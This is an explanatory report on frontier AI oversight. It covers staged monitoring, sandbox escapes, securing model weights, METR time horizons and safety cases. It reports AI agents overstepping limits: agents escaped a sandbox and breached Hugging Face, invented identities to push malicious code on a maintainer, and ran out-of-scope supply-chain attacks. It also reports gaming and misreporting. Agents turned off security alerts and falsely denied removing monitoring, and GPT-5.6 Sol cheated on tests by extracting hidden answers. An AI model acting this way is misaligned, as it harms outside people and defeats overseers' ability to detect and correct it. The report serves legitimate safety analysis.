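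The monitoring works in stages, starting with checks that use little compute. Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and pass on anything they flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't flag, in case they have missed an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Another model then reviews the monitored model's recent reasoning and actions. If it flags a possible problem, an investigating agent reads the full record and decides whether to alert a person. The system adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

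OpenAI tested the system by replaying its records of the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. Diario TI points out that no independent party has published a validation of this result. OpenAI also built the monitors after the incident, when it knew what behaviour they had to catch. The replay shows that the system can recognise the July incident, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of escape.

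The figure also depends on which event counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. An alert half an hour after they reached the website would have given OpenAI three days' warning. OpenAI seems to have counted from a later step, probably an escape from the sandbox on 9 July. If so, the replay does not show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier internet access.

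The September escape was a better test because OpenAI could not have tuned its monitors to it in advance. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is evidence of improvement over July, when it took eight days. But it is a single case reported by the company, and it doesn't show how many escapes the monitors miss.

On 27 June a tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. It can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家, and does not require each research team to build its own shutdown mechanism.

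The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they are a small part of the total delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert takes that long and responders then take the full 30 minutes to decide, agents have just over an hour before the stop takes effect, plus however long the monitors took to detect something suspicious. That would probably have been quick enough in July, when the agents needed up to 13 hours to extend their control across Hugging Face's systems. It may be too slow for more capable agents.

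Monitoring also depends on agents not interfering with it. Engadget describes two cases from October in which OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring while working on ordinary coding tasks. One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team, citing an instruction not to send messages about its task. The other removed the monitoring system from a program and then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

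The July agents had tried to tamper with their records too. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found small falsifications that made it appear the agent had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a separate record. The monitoring's reliability would then depend on how well OpenAI protects that record from the agents.

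### Keeping the weights from thieves

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses control of the model as completely as if it had published them, except that the thief decides who else gets them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop.

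| Security level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Approximate resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
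| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024 RAND judged that developers could not reach level 5 without years of work and help from governments. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 3 should also stop amateurs. Each level is defined by the attackers a developer can stop rather than the measures it takes, which makes the levels hard to verify. An auditor can check whether a company requires two people to approve access to the weights, but establishing that the company would withstand a state agency is much harder.

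Because model weights are large files, developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit does not stop someone who finds another way out of the network or carries the weights out on a disk.

Developers' public claims about security mostly describe the measures they take. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve access. The company designed this standard to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically target the company or the most sophisticated insiders. That is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, with an exception for some insiders.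 Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year refers to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for more dangerous capabilities, but these recommendations do not show which level the company has reached. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, cited access controls, penetration tests (attempted break-ins that a company commissions against itself) and rewards for people who report flaws.

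Little of this has been publicly verified. Anthropic and OpenAI hold commercial security certificates, for which outside auditors check that a company follows a recognised set of controls. These audits are not designed to determine whether the controls would stop a well-funded group from stealing a frontier model's weights. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings about the July incident, but it was advising the company, and its task was to establish what had happened. Developers have some reason to keep their defences secret, since a detailed description would help thieves, but an outside assessor could examine the defences in confidence and publish only the level of security reached.

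The July incident gives a rare view of how one developer manages its weights. After the breach, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies available elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. By 23 July staff had reported that the whole family of models was shut down and its weights were locked away. But a developer has to know where all its copies are to protect them all, and OpenAI found another version from the same family only after that report. It shut that version down on 29 July.

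The incident also linked containing models to protecting them, because agents with administrator access to a research cluster are in a similar position to a malicious insider, although OpenAI's account doesn't describe any theft of weights. The resources in RAND's table may also be out of date, because they are based on people doing most of the work. OpenAI warns that organisations should no longer expect the limits of human attention and coordination to slow a sophisticated attack. If agents can do much of what used to require ten professionals, an attacker with a level 2 budget may be able to mount a level 3 operation, and a developer's security level could fall without any change in its defences.

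### Harm before release

A check at public release would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that led it. Developers may keep other research models in-house indefinitely, so a release check would never apply to those models.

Hugging Face was harmed by a configuration that nobody would ever sell, and developers have to keep using such configurations to learn what their models can do. The artificial conditions of the test may explain the danger. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions of its coding product could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. This is a reasonable argument that the public version poses much less risk to customers, but regulators who concentrated on that version would not address the risk that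 testing poses to outside companies.

More testing before release can therefore increase the risk to outsiders if the test environment isn't secure. A developer needs evidence of containment before it starts a dangerous test, and in some cases before it starts training, since the escapes in May and September happened in training runs. It also needs evidence about monitoring before staff use the model in their daily work, which gives the model access to internal code and systems.

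Before the breach, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might have reached that threshold until 7 August, after the breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers internal deployment in some cases. Since the breach, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

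Earlier checks are expensive. OpenAI says its stricter test environments have caused significant costs and delays, and a company may fall behind its competitors if it is the only one to adopt them. A release check is also still necessary, because the public can misuse a model only after gaining access to it.

Theft can also happen long before release. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a thief can take one before anyone has tested it. The developer therefore has to decide how well to protect the weights before it knows how dangerous the model is.

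## How reliably do the most capable systems stay within their instructions?

The most capable agents can finish some tasks that would take a skilled person days, but their success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. In tests, some have also attacked people and organisations they were not authorised to target.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to total last year's payments to suppliers. The agent may overlook an invoice and get the total wrong. It may give a different total when the manager repeats the request. Or it may notice that an invoice is missing, log in to a colleague's email with a password it found on a shared drive, and return the correct total. A test that checks only the total would count that last run as a success, so testers also have to examine the agent's actions to learn whether it stayed within its authority.

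### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. The tasks mainly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the same measure for an 80% chance. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so neither horizon is the time an agent spends working.

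A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP's interview with one of the researchers, *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Someone who saw only the 50% figure might give the model half a day's work, but a user who needs it to succeed four times in five would need to keep to tasks of under half an hour.

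Many uses need a much higher success rate than 80%. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.58, which would put its horizon at about seven minutes for 90% success and about seven seconds for 99%. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

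METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Before then, the highest 80% horizon on its chart was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam). That is nearly nine times the figure for Opus 4.5, although METR enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a statistical mistake between the two measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that frontier models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, no model met the standard on work that requires judgement.

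The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR (2026) introduced a set of tasks in January and used it until the November update, which added much longer tasks. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people.

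Figures from work inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Naam uses such data to calculate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

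Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap between METR's figures and the companies' arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while by Naam's account an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear goals that software can check. METR itself found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The companies' figures are probably the better guide for a manager deciding what to delegate, even though the companies produced them and had to estimate how long a person would have taken.

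### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), written when horizons were much shorter, observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps. Compounding errors could explain this. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 80%, it has to get each step right about 99.8% of the time, which means cutting its error rate from one step in 100 to about one in 450.

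This example assumes that errors are independent and that no one corrects them, but agents do correct some of their errors. If an agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to an effective rate of 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. However, agents can't undo some mistakes, such as sending a payment that can't be recalled.

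The steps in a task are probably not independent either. An agent that misreads its instructions at the third step may carry out the next 97 steps perfectly and still produce something useless.

METR's results also suggest that compounding is only part of the explanation. If every task were a chain of equally risky steps, a model's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, because a success rate of 50% allows about 3.1 times as many steps as one of 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was more than ten, probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and a model will fail at some of them however short they are.

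### Different results on the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring whether an agent that repeats a task succeeds or fails consistently, takes a similar route each time, and uses similar amounts of time and money. Outcomes are perfectly consistent even if the agent fails every time, or if it always succeeds but by different routes. Variation in the route makes auditing harder, because an inspector who approves one run has learned less about the next.

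When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance of success on most of these tasks. Running the agent again helps only on tasks with mixed results, and only if the user can tell which answer is right.

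A more recent measure is AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model therefore got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

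Very different levels of accuracy per attempt could produce that result. If every question were equally hard, Astra would have to be right on about 91% of attempts, because 0.91^5 is about 0.625. If it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, its accuracy per attempt would be only 62.5%. The second case is easier to manage, since a company could identify the kinds of question the model gets wrong and leave them to its staff. Errors that come and go are harder to plan for, because an answer that was right during a trial may be wrong afterwards.

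### When a model cheats on the test

An agent can also produce the right output by forbidden means. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

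METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. The highest figure is far beyond the range METR's tasks could measure at the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

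The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant one for judging reliability, because someone who asks for working software and gets a program written to fool the tests has not received what they asked for, and may not find out until the program fails in use. The figure may underestimate what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate could differ with other wording.

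### Acting beyond what anyone authorised

The two most informative outside studies of agents exceeding their authority come from the UK AI Security Institute. The first, *Incident Report*, describes a routine test in which agents attacking simulated networks also took action against real people between 25 and 28 July 2026. The institute had tested seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools and, as is common in such tests, had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

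The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. The actions are too closely connected for these counts to give a dependable rate. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent also left accounts and files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

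In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. Scientific American reports that the institute called this the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

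The institute's second study tested the agents in a full simulation with no real people to attack, again with the cyber classifiers off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In these attacks, the agent tampered with software that its real target depended on.

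OpenAI had found the opposite. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test, designed after the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, Astra's system card also describes outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. Socket criticises the announcement for omitting these findings.

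Both results can be correct because the rate depends on the test. Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases in OpenAI's test but completed an out-of-scope attack in only 6.3% of runs in the institute's. OpenAI built its test around a known incident, and a model that has learned to avoid that behaviour may still overstep in a different situation. The institute's figures count completed attacks, so some of the difference between the models may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attack. Astra's 0% is therefore encouraging about one kind of failure but doesn't establish that the model stays within its authority in general.

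METR gives another reason to be cautious about low rates of misbehaviour. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it.

### Do the tests invite the behaviour?

The software developer Simon Willison found the July incident "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had switched off the classifiers and placed no restrictions on the network. The institute accepts much of this criticism. It acknowledges that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, that the public can't buy the models in this configuration, and that it can't yet say how likely such actions are elsewhere. It would be a serious mistake to treat 10 runs in 122 as the failure rate of a product.

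The studies are more informative about the model itself, because switching off a classifier doesn't change what the model tries to do. Even when it is on, a classifier trained to recognise cyberattacks might not detect an agent logging in to a colleague's email to find an invoice. In such cases the user depends on the model's own restraint, which is what remained when the institute removed the classifiers. Developers also run models without these safeguards in their tests, and some of those tests have led to breaches of real organisations.

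The complaint that the tests invited the behaviour is harder to answer. In several runs, the institute had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could solve the task only by exceeding the intended scope. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. And users can't be expected to list everything an agent must not do, just as employers don't have to tell new staff not to invent false identities.

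Breaking a stated limit is different, however, from failing to infer an unstated one. The July incident mostly concerned unstated limits. It would have been stronger evidence of disobedience if the agents had contacted outsiders after the institute had forbidden it. The outside tests of Astra come closer to showing disobedience. Socket notes that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a human's approval, so in those cases it had apparently recognised that it needed permission.

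The institute also can't be sure when the July agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and its analysis so far is mixed. An agent that thinks it's playing a game may attack a fictional maintainer without being willing to attack a real one. This makes the incident weaker evidence of bad intentions, but the maintainer received the malicious code whatever the agent believed.

Most of these objections don't apply to evidence from ordinary work. The two OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring in October were doing routine coding. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These cases don't show how often such failures happen, but they make it difficult to blame the whole problem on permissive tests.

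### Why rare failures can cost more as models improve

Better training may make agents overstep their instructions less often, but the total harm can still rise. Greater capability tends to increase both the number of tasks people give to agents and the damage an agent does when it oversteps.

Rapid growth in the use of agents can outpace a fall in their failure rate. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, reached $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. On the company's computer-use benchmark, misaligned outcomes were about five and a half times rarer with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. If use kept growing by 62% a month, it would cancel out that improvement in under four months. This is an illustration, since one month's growth is a poor basis for a forecast and spending isn't the same as the number of tasks.

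Damage per failure can rise as agents become more capable, because they are more likely to succeed at the harmful actions they attempt. Suppose an older agent attempts something harmful in 1% of tasks and succeeds in one attempt out of 20, so it does harm in one task in 2,000. A newer agent that makes half as many attempts but succeeds in half of them does harm in one task in 400. A test that counted only attempts would make the newer agent look twice as well behaved, even though it does harm five times as often.

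The July incident suggests this is a realistic concern. The attempted attack on the open-source project failed because a person was alert, and the institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. It doubts that such vigilance would reliably stop a more capable agent. Longer tasks add to the problem because an agent with a week's work may take thousands of actions before anyone looks at the result, often with access to more systems, whereas an agent on a five-minute task returns to its user before it can do much.

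Greater capability can also reduce harm. An agent that understands its task better is less likely to delete the wrong files by accident, and an agent that can solve a problem honestly has less reason to cheat. In browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. Greater capability therefore makes agents safer overall only if their restraint improves faster than how widely they are used and how much damage they can do.

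Results for the newest models are mixed. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions can keep users from checking how an agent got around a problem. For example, a user who isn't told that an invoice was missing has no reason to ask how the agent found it.

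## What evidence would justify deploying a system?

A system that sometimes fails can still be worth deploying, but test results alone can't justify the decision. Someone also has to explain why the remaining failures are tolerable in the intended use. A safety case is that explanation, written as an argument backed by evidence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that the developer must explain why its test scores and list of good practices show that the system is safe enough.

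The developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system can be deployed. All of them start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a developer with inconclusive evidence hasn't made its case, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in hazardous industries had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this didn't encourage a company to assess its own system as a whole. Some regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must now approve an operator's safety case before granting a licence. Aerospace and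 self-driving car companies also use safety cases.

The idea of a safety case reached frontier AI in 2024. Much of the later work builds on two papers from that year, one by Buhl and colleagues and the other, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute also took up the subject that year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced them as well.

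A safety framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. A developer can't complete a safety case just by showing that it followed its framework. As Buhl and colleagues point out, the developer also has to justify the framework, for example by explaining why a model below a capability threshold is safe enough to release.

### The parts of a safety case

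A safety case argues for a top claim, which names the system, its use and the acceptable level of risk. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. The figure is an illustration, and they don't claim that a case like their sketch would be good enough. But a claim with a number is much easier to dispute than a claim that the model is "safe". The number also shows how hard the claim is to support, since ordinary testing can't measure a risk that small.

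The top claim must also cover a limited period. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompts and surrounding software, and for some further training of the model. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

The sub-claims below the top claim should together imply that it is true. The developer has to explain why they do, and why the evidence supports each sub-claim. This reasoning is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published example that cited evidence for the claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

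A model's failure on 50 hacking exercises would help justify deploying it only if the exercises resemble the attacks people fear, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and users can't make it much better at hacking after release. Once the developer writes down these assumptions, critics can challenge each one.

A defeater is a fact that would undo a claim or break the link between a claim and its evidence. For example, if the testing software had cut the model off after ten minutes, the 50 failures would be weak evidence, even though every score was correct. It is good practice to search for defeaters deliberately. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining assurance cases, requires arguments against a claim as well as for it, plus an assessment of any remaining doubt.

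### Arguing that the model cannot do the harm

Clymer and colleagues sort the main arguments that an AI system is safe to deploy by how powerful the system is. The simplest, the inability argument, is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, whatever it or its users tried to do.

The evidence comes mainly from capability tests. The developer asks experts which abilities would make a catastrophe possible, then tests whether the model has them. Buhl and colleagues add outside red-teaming and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release through better tools and prompts. Testers have to try hard to bring out the model's abilities, because a half-hearted test favours the developer.

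An inability argument is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the model's intentions or the strength of its safeguards. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, a jailbreak won't change that. The argument could even justify publishing the weights, if the tests accounted for capabilities others might add by training the model further.

The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm stops working when the model gains the ability, or when testers can no longer rule it out. In 2025, several developers could no longer rule it out for biological and chemical weapons. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra has completed the UK institute's hardest simulated attack, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the model is incapable of serious attacks. Developers can still use inability arguments for smaller models and for some other kinds of harm, but the most capable systems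 increasingly need a different argument.

### Arguing that safeguards would prevent the harm

A control argument is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe, even though it has the dangerous ability, because of the measures around it. These measures include classifiers, account checks and monitoring to guard against misuse, and isolation, limited permissions and human approval to guard against harmful actions by the model itself.

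The evidence has to come from attacks on the complete set of safeguards. To test for misuse, red teams try to get forbidden help from the system the public will use. To test for misbehaviour by the model, they work out what a hostile model might do and check whether the safeguards would stop it. The developer also has to show that staff would respond to alerts in time to prevent harm.

A control argument assumes that the red team's best attack strategy is at least as effective as any the model could find. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies safety cases to models that might manipulate people, argues that this assumption becomes difficult to defend once the model is about as capable as human experts, because it might find a strategy that the red team missed. The paper expects both inability and control arguments to fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

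Failures in practice have weakened some control arguments. The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, and OpenAI's agents got past isolation in July and September. A developer can still argue that a safeguard delays an attacker for long enough, or that monitors will catch an escape before it does damage, but it must then provide evidence of how long the delay lasts or how quickly the monitors catch an escape.

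Another weakness of monitoring is that it relies heavily on the model's written reasoning. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the monitorability of frontier models is degrading. They wrote this letter in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. OpenAI made a similar point around the start of December, when it said that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. It proposed that the criteria for crossing the first of a series of shared capability limits focus on monitorability. A control argument that was sound for one model may therefore fail for its successor, even with the same safeguards.

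### Arguing that the model can be trusted

In a trustworthiness argument, a developer claims that the model will behave as intended even though it could cause serious harm. The developer could support this claim with records showing that training did not reward deception, tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and a history of good conduct in real work.

A planned assessment at OpenAI shows what such an argument looks like when someone breaks it into sub-claims. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims:

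- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not draw out subversion
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The four claims depend on one another. A clean record in tests and internal use is reassuring only if subversion would have been visible, so the claim about detection supports the two before it. If models learned to keep reasoning about subversion out of their written thoughts, a clean record would be much weaker evidence.

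A very capable model could in principle be very trustworthy, so trustworthiness arguments can still hold as capability grows. But the evidence for them becomes harder to interpret. A more capable model may be better at recognising a test and may behave well for that reason. Good behaviour in one situation may also not carry over to another, as the conflicting results of OpenAI's and the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

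A model that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to do harm. To address misuse, the developer would have to argue that the model recognises and refuses harmful requests, but jailbreaks are direct evidence against this.

For the most powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues also include arguments from deference, in which credible AI advisers assert that the system is safe. Someone would first have to show that the advisers are credible, which seems to require a trustworthiness argument about them.

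Most real cases will combine these arguments, and the balance changes as a model gains access to more people and systems. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain. During deployment, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important. This is sensible, but the argument for release then depends more on trustworthiness, which is the hardest to obtain evidence for.

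### A worked case: a coding agent in a payments company

A payments company with 200 engineers, for example, might want to use a coding agent on its own software. The agent would propose code changes, and an automatic reviewer and a human engineer would check each one before it goes live.

The company's board decides to accept at most one serious incident, such as a change that sends payments to the wrong accounts, every two years, or an average of 0.25 every six months. The top claim is that all 200 engineers can use the agent for six months without exceeding that limit. The company expects each engineer to use it for about 100 changes, or 20,000 in total.

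An agent that can write useful payments code can also write harmful payments code, so the safety case can't rest on the agent being unable to cause harm. Its three sub-claims use other kinds of argument.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a seriously harmful change about once in 10,000 changes | In a trial on a copy of the code, engineers examined 20,000 changes and found two | Trustworthiness |
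| The reviewers catch 95% of harmful changes | Engineers secretly planted 200 harmful changes, and the reviewers caught 190 | Control |
| The agent can't put code into the live system without review | The agent has no login for the live system, and testers spent two weeks trying to make it get in without success | Control |

The agent should propose about two harmful changes in 20,000. Because it can't avoid review, both go to the reviewers, who miss 5% of harmful changes. The expected number of incidents is therefore 2 × 0.05, or 0.1, which is below the limit of 0.25. On this evidence, the board would approve the agent.

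Then an engineer the company asked to look for flaws finds a defeater. The automatic reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, so it may miss the mistakes the agent tends to make. The first test couldn't reveal this, because people had written all the planted changes. The company repeats the test with 100 harmful changes written by the agent, and the reviewers catch only 70.

The miss rate is now 30%, and the expected number of incidents rises to 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. This is more than twice the limit, so the board can't approve the original plan.

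The board can still approve a smaller deployment. If 25 engineers use the agent, they will make about 2,500 changes, and the expected number of incidents falls to 2,500 × 0.0001 × 0.3, or 0.075. The extra margin is useful because the estimate of one harmful change in 10,000 comes from only two cases. Even if the true rate were three times as high, the expected number would be 0.225, still within the limit. The board approves 25 engineers for six months, asks for an automatic reviewer based on a different model, and requires a new safety case before anyone else uses the agent or its developer updates the model.

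*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder version of this problem, in which the model may be scheming, or hiding its real aims. In the paper's example, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier coding agent to write code for its products. Scheming would undermine the payments company's trial, since a scheming agent might behave well while engineers were examining every change and cause harm later. The calculation above treats harmful changes as chance events, which is reasonable for mistakes but not for sabotage.

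RobotCorp also has less room to correct an error. Timing complicates the claim that it could take the agent down, because there is a delay between detection and response, the agent may become more capable during the period the claim covers, and products already shipped may contain harmful code. A payments company may be able to reverse a bad change within minutes, but RobotCorp would have to reach every robot it had sold.

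In both examples, looking for flaws changes the plan. Barrett and colleagues found that their analysis led to changes in the decision, the system and the argument for its safety. They also found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying model, which customers could use as components of their own safety cases. Frontier developers don't currently provide these, so a company like RobotCorp has to find out much of what it needs to know for itself.

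### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

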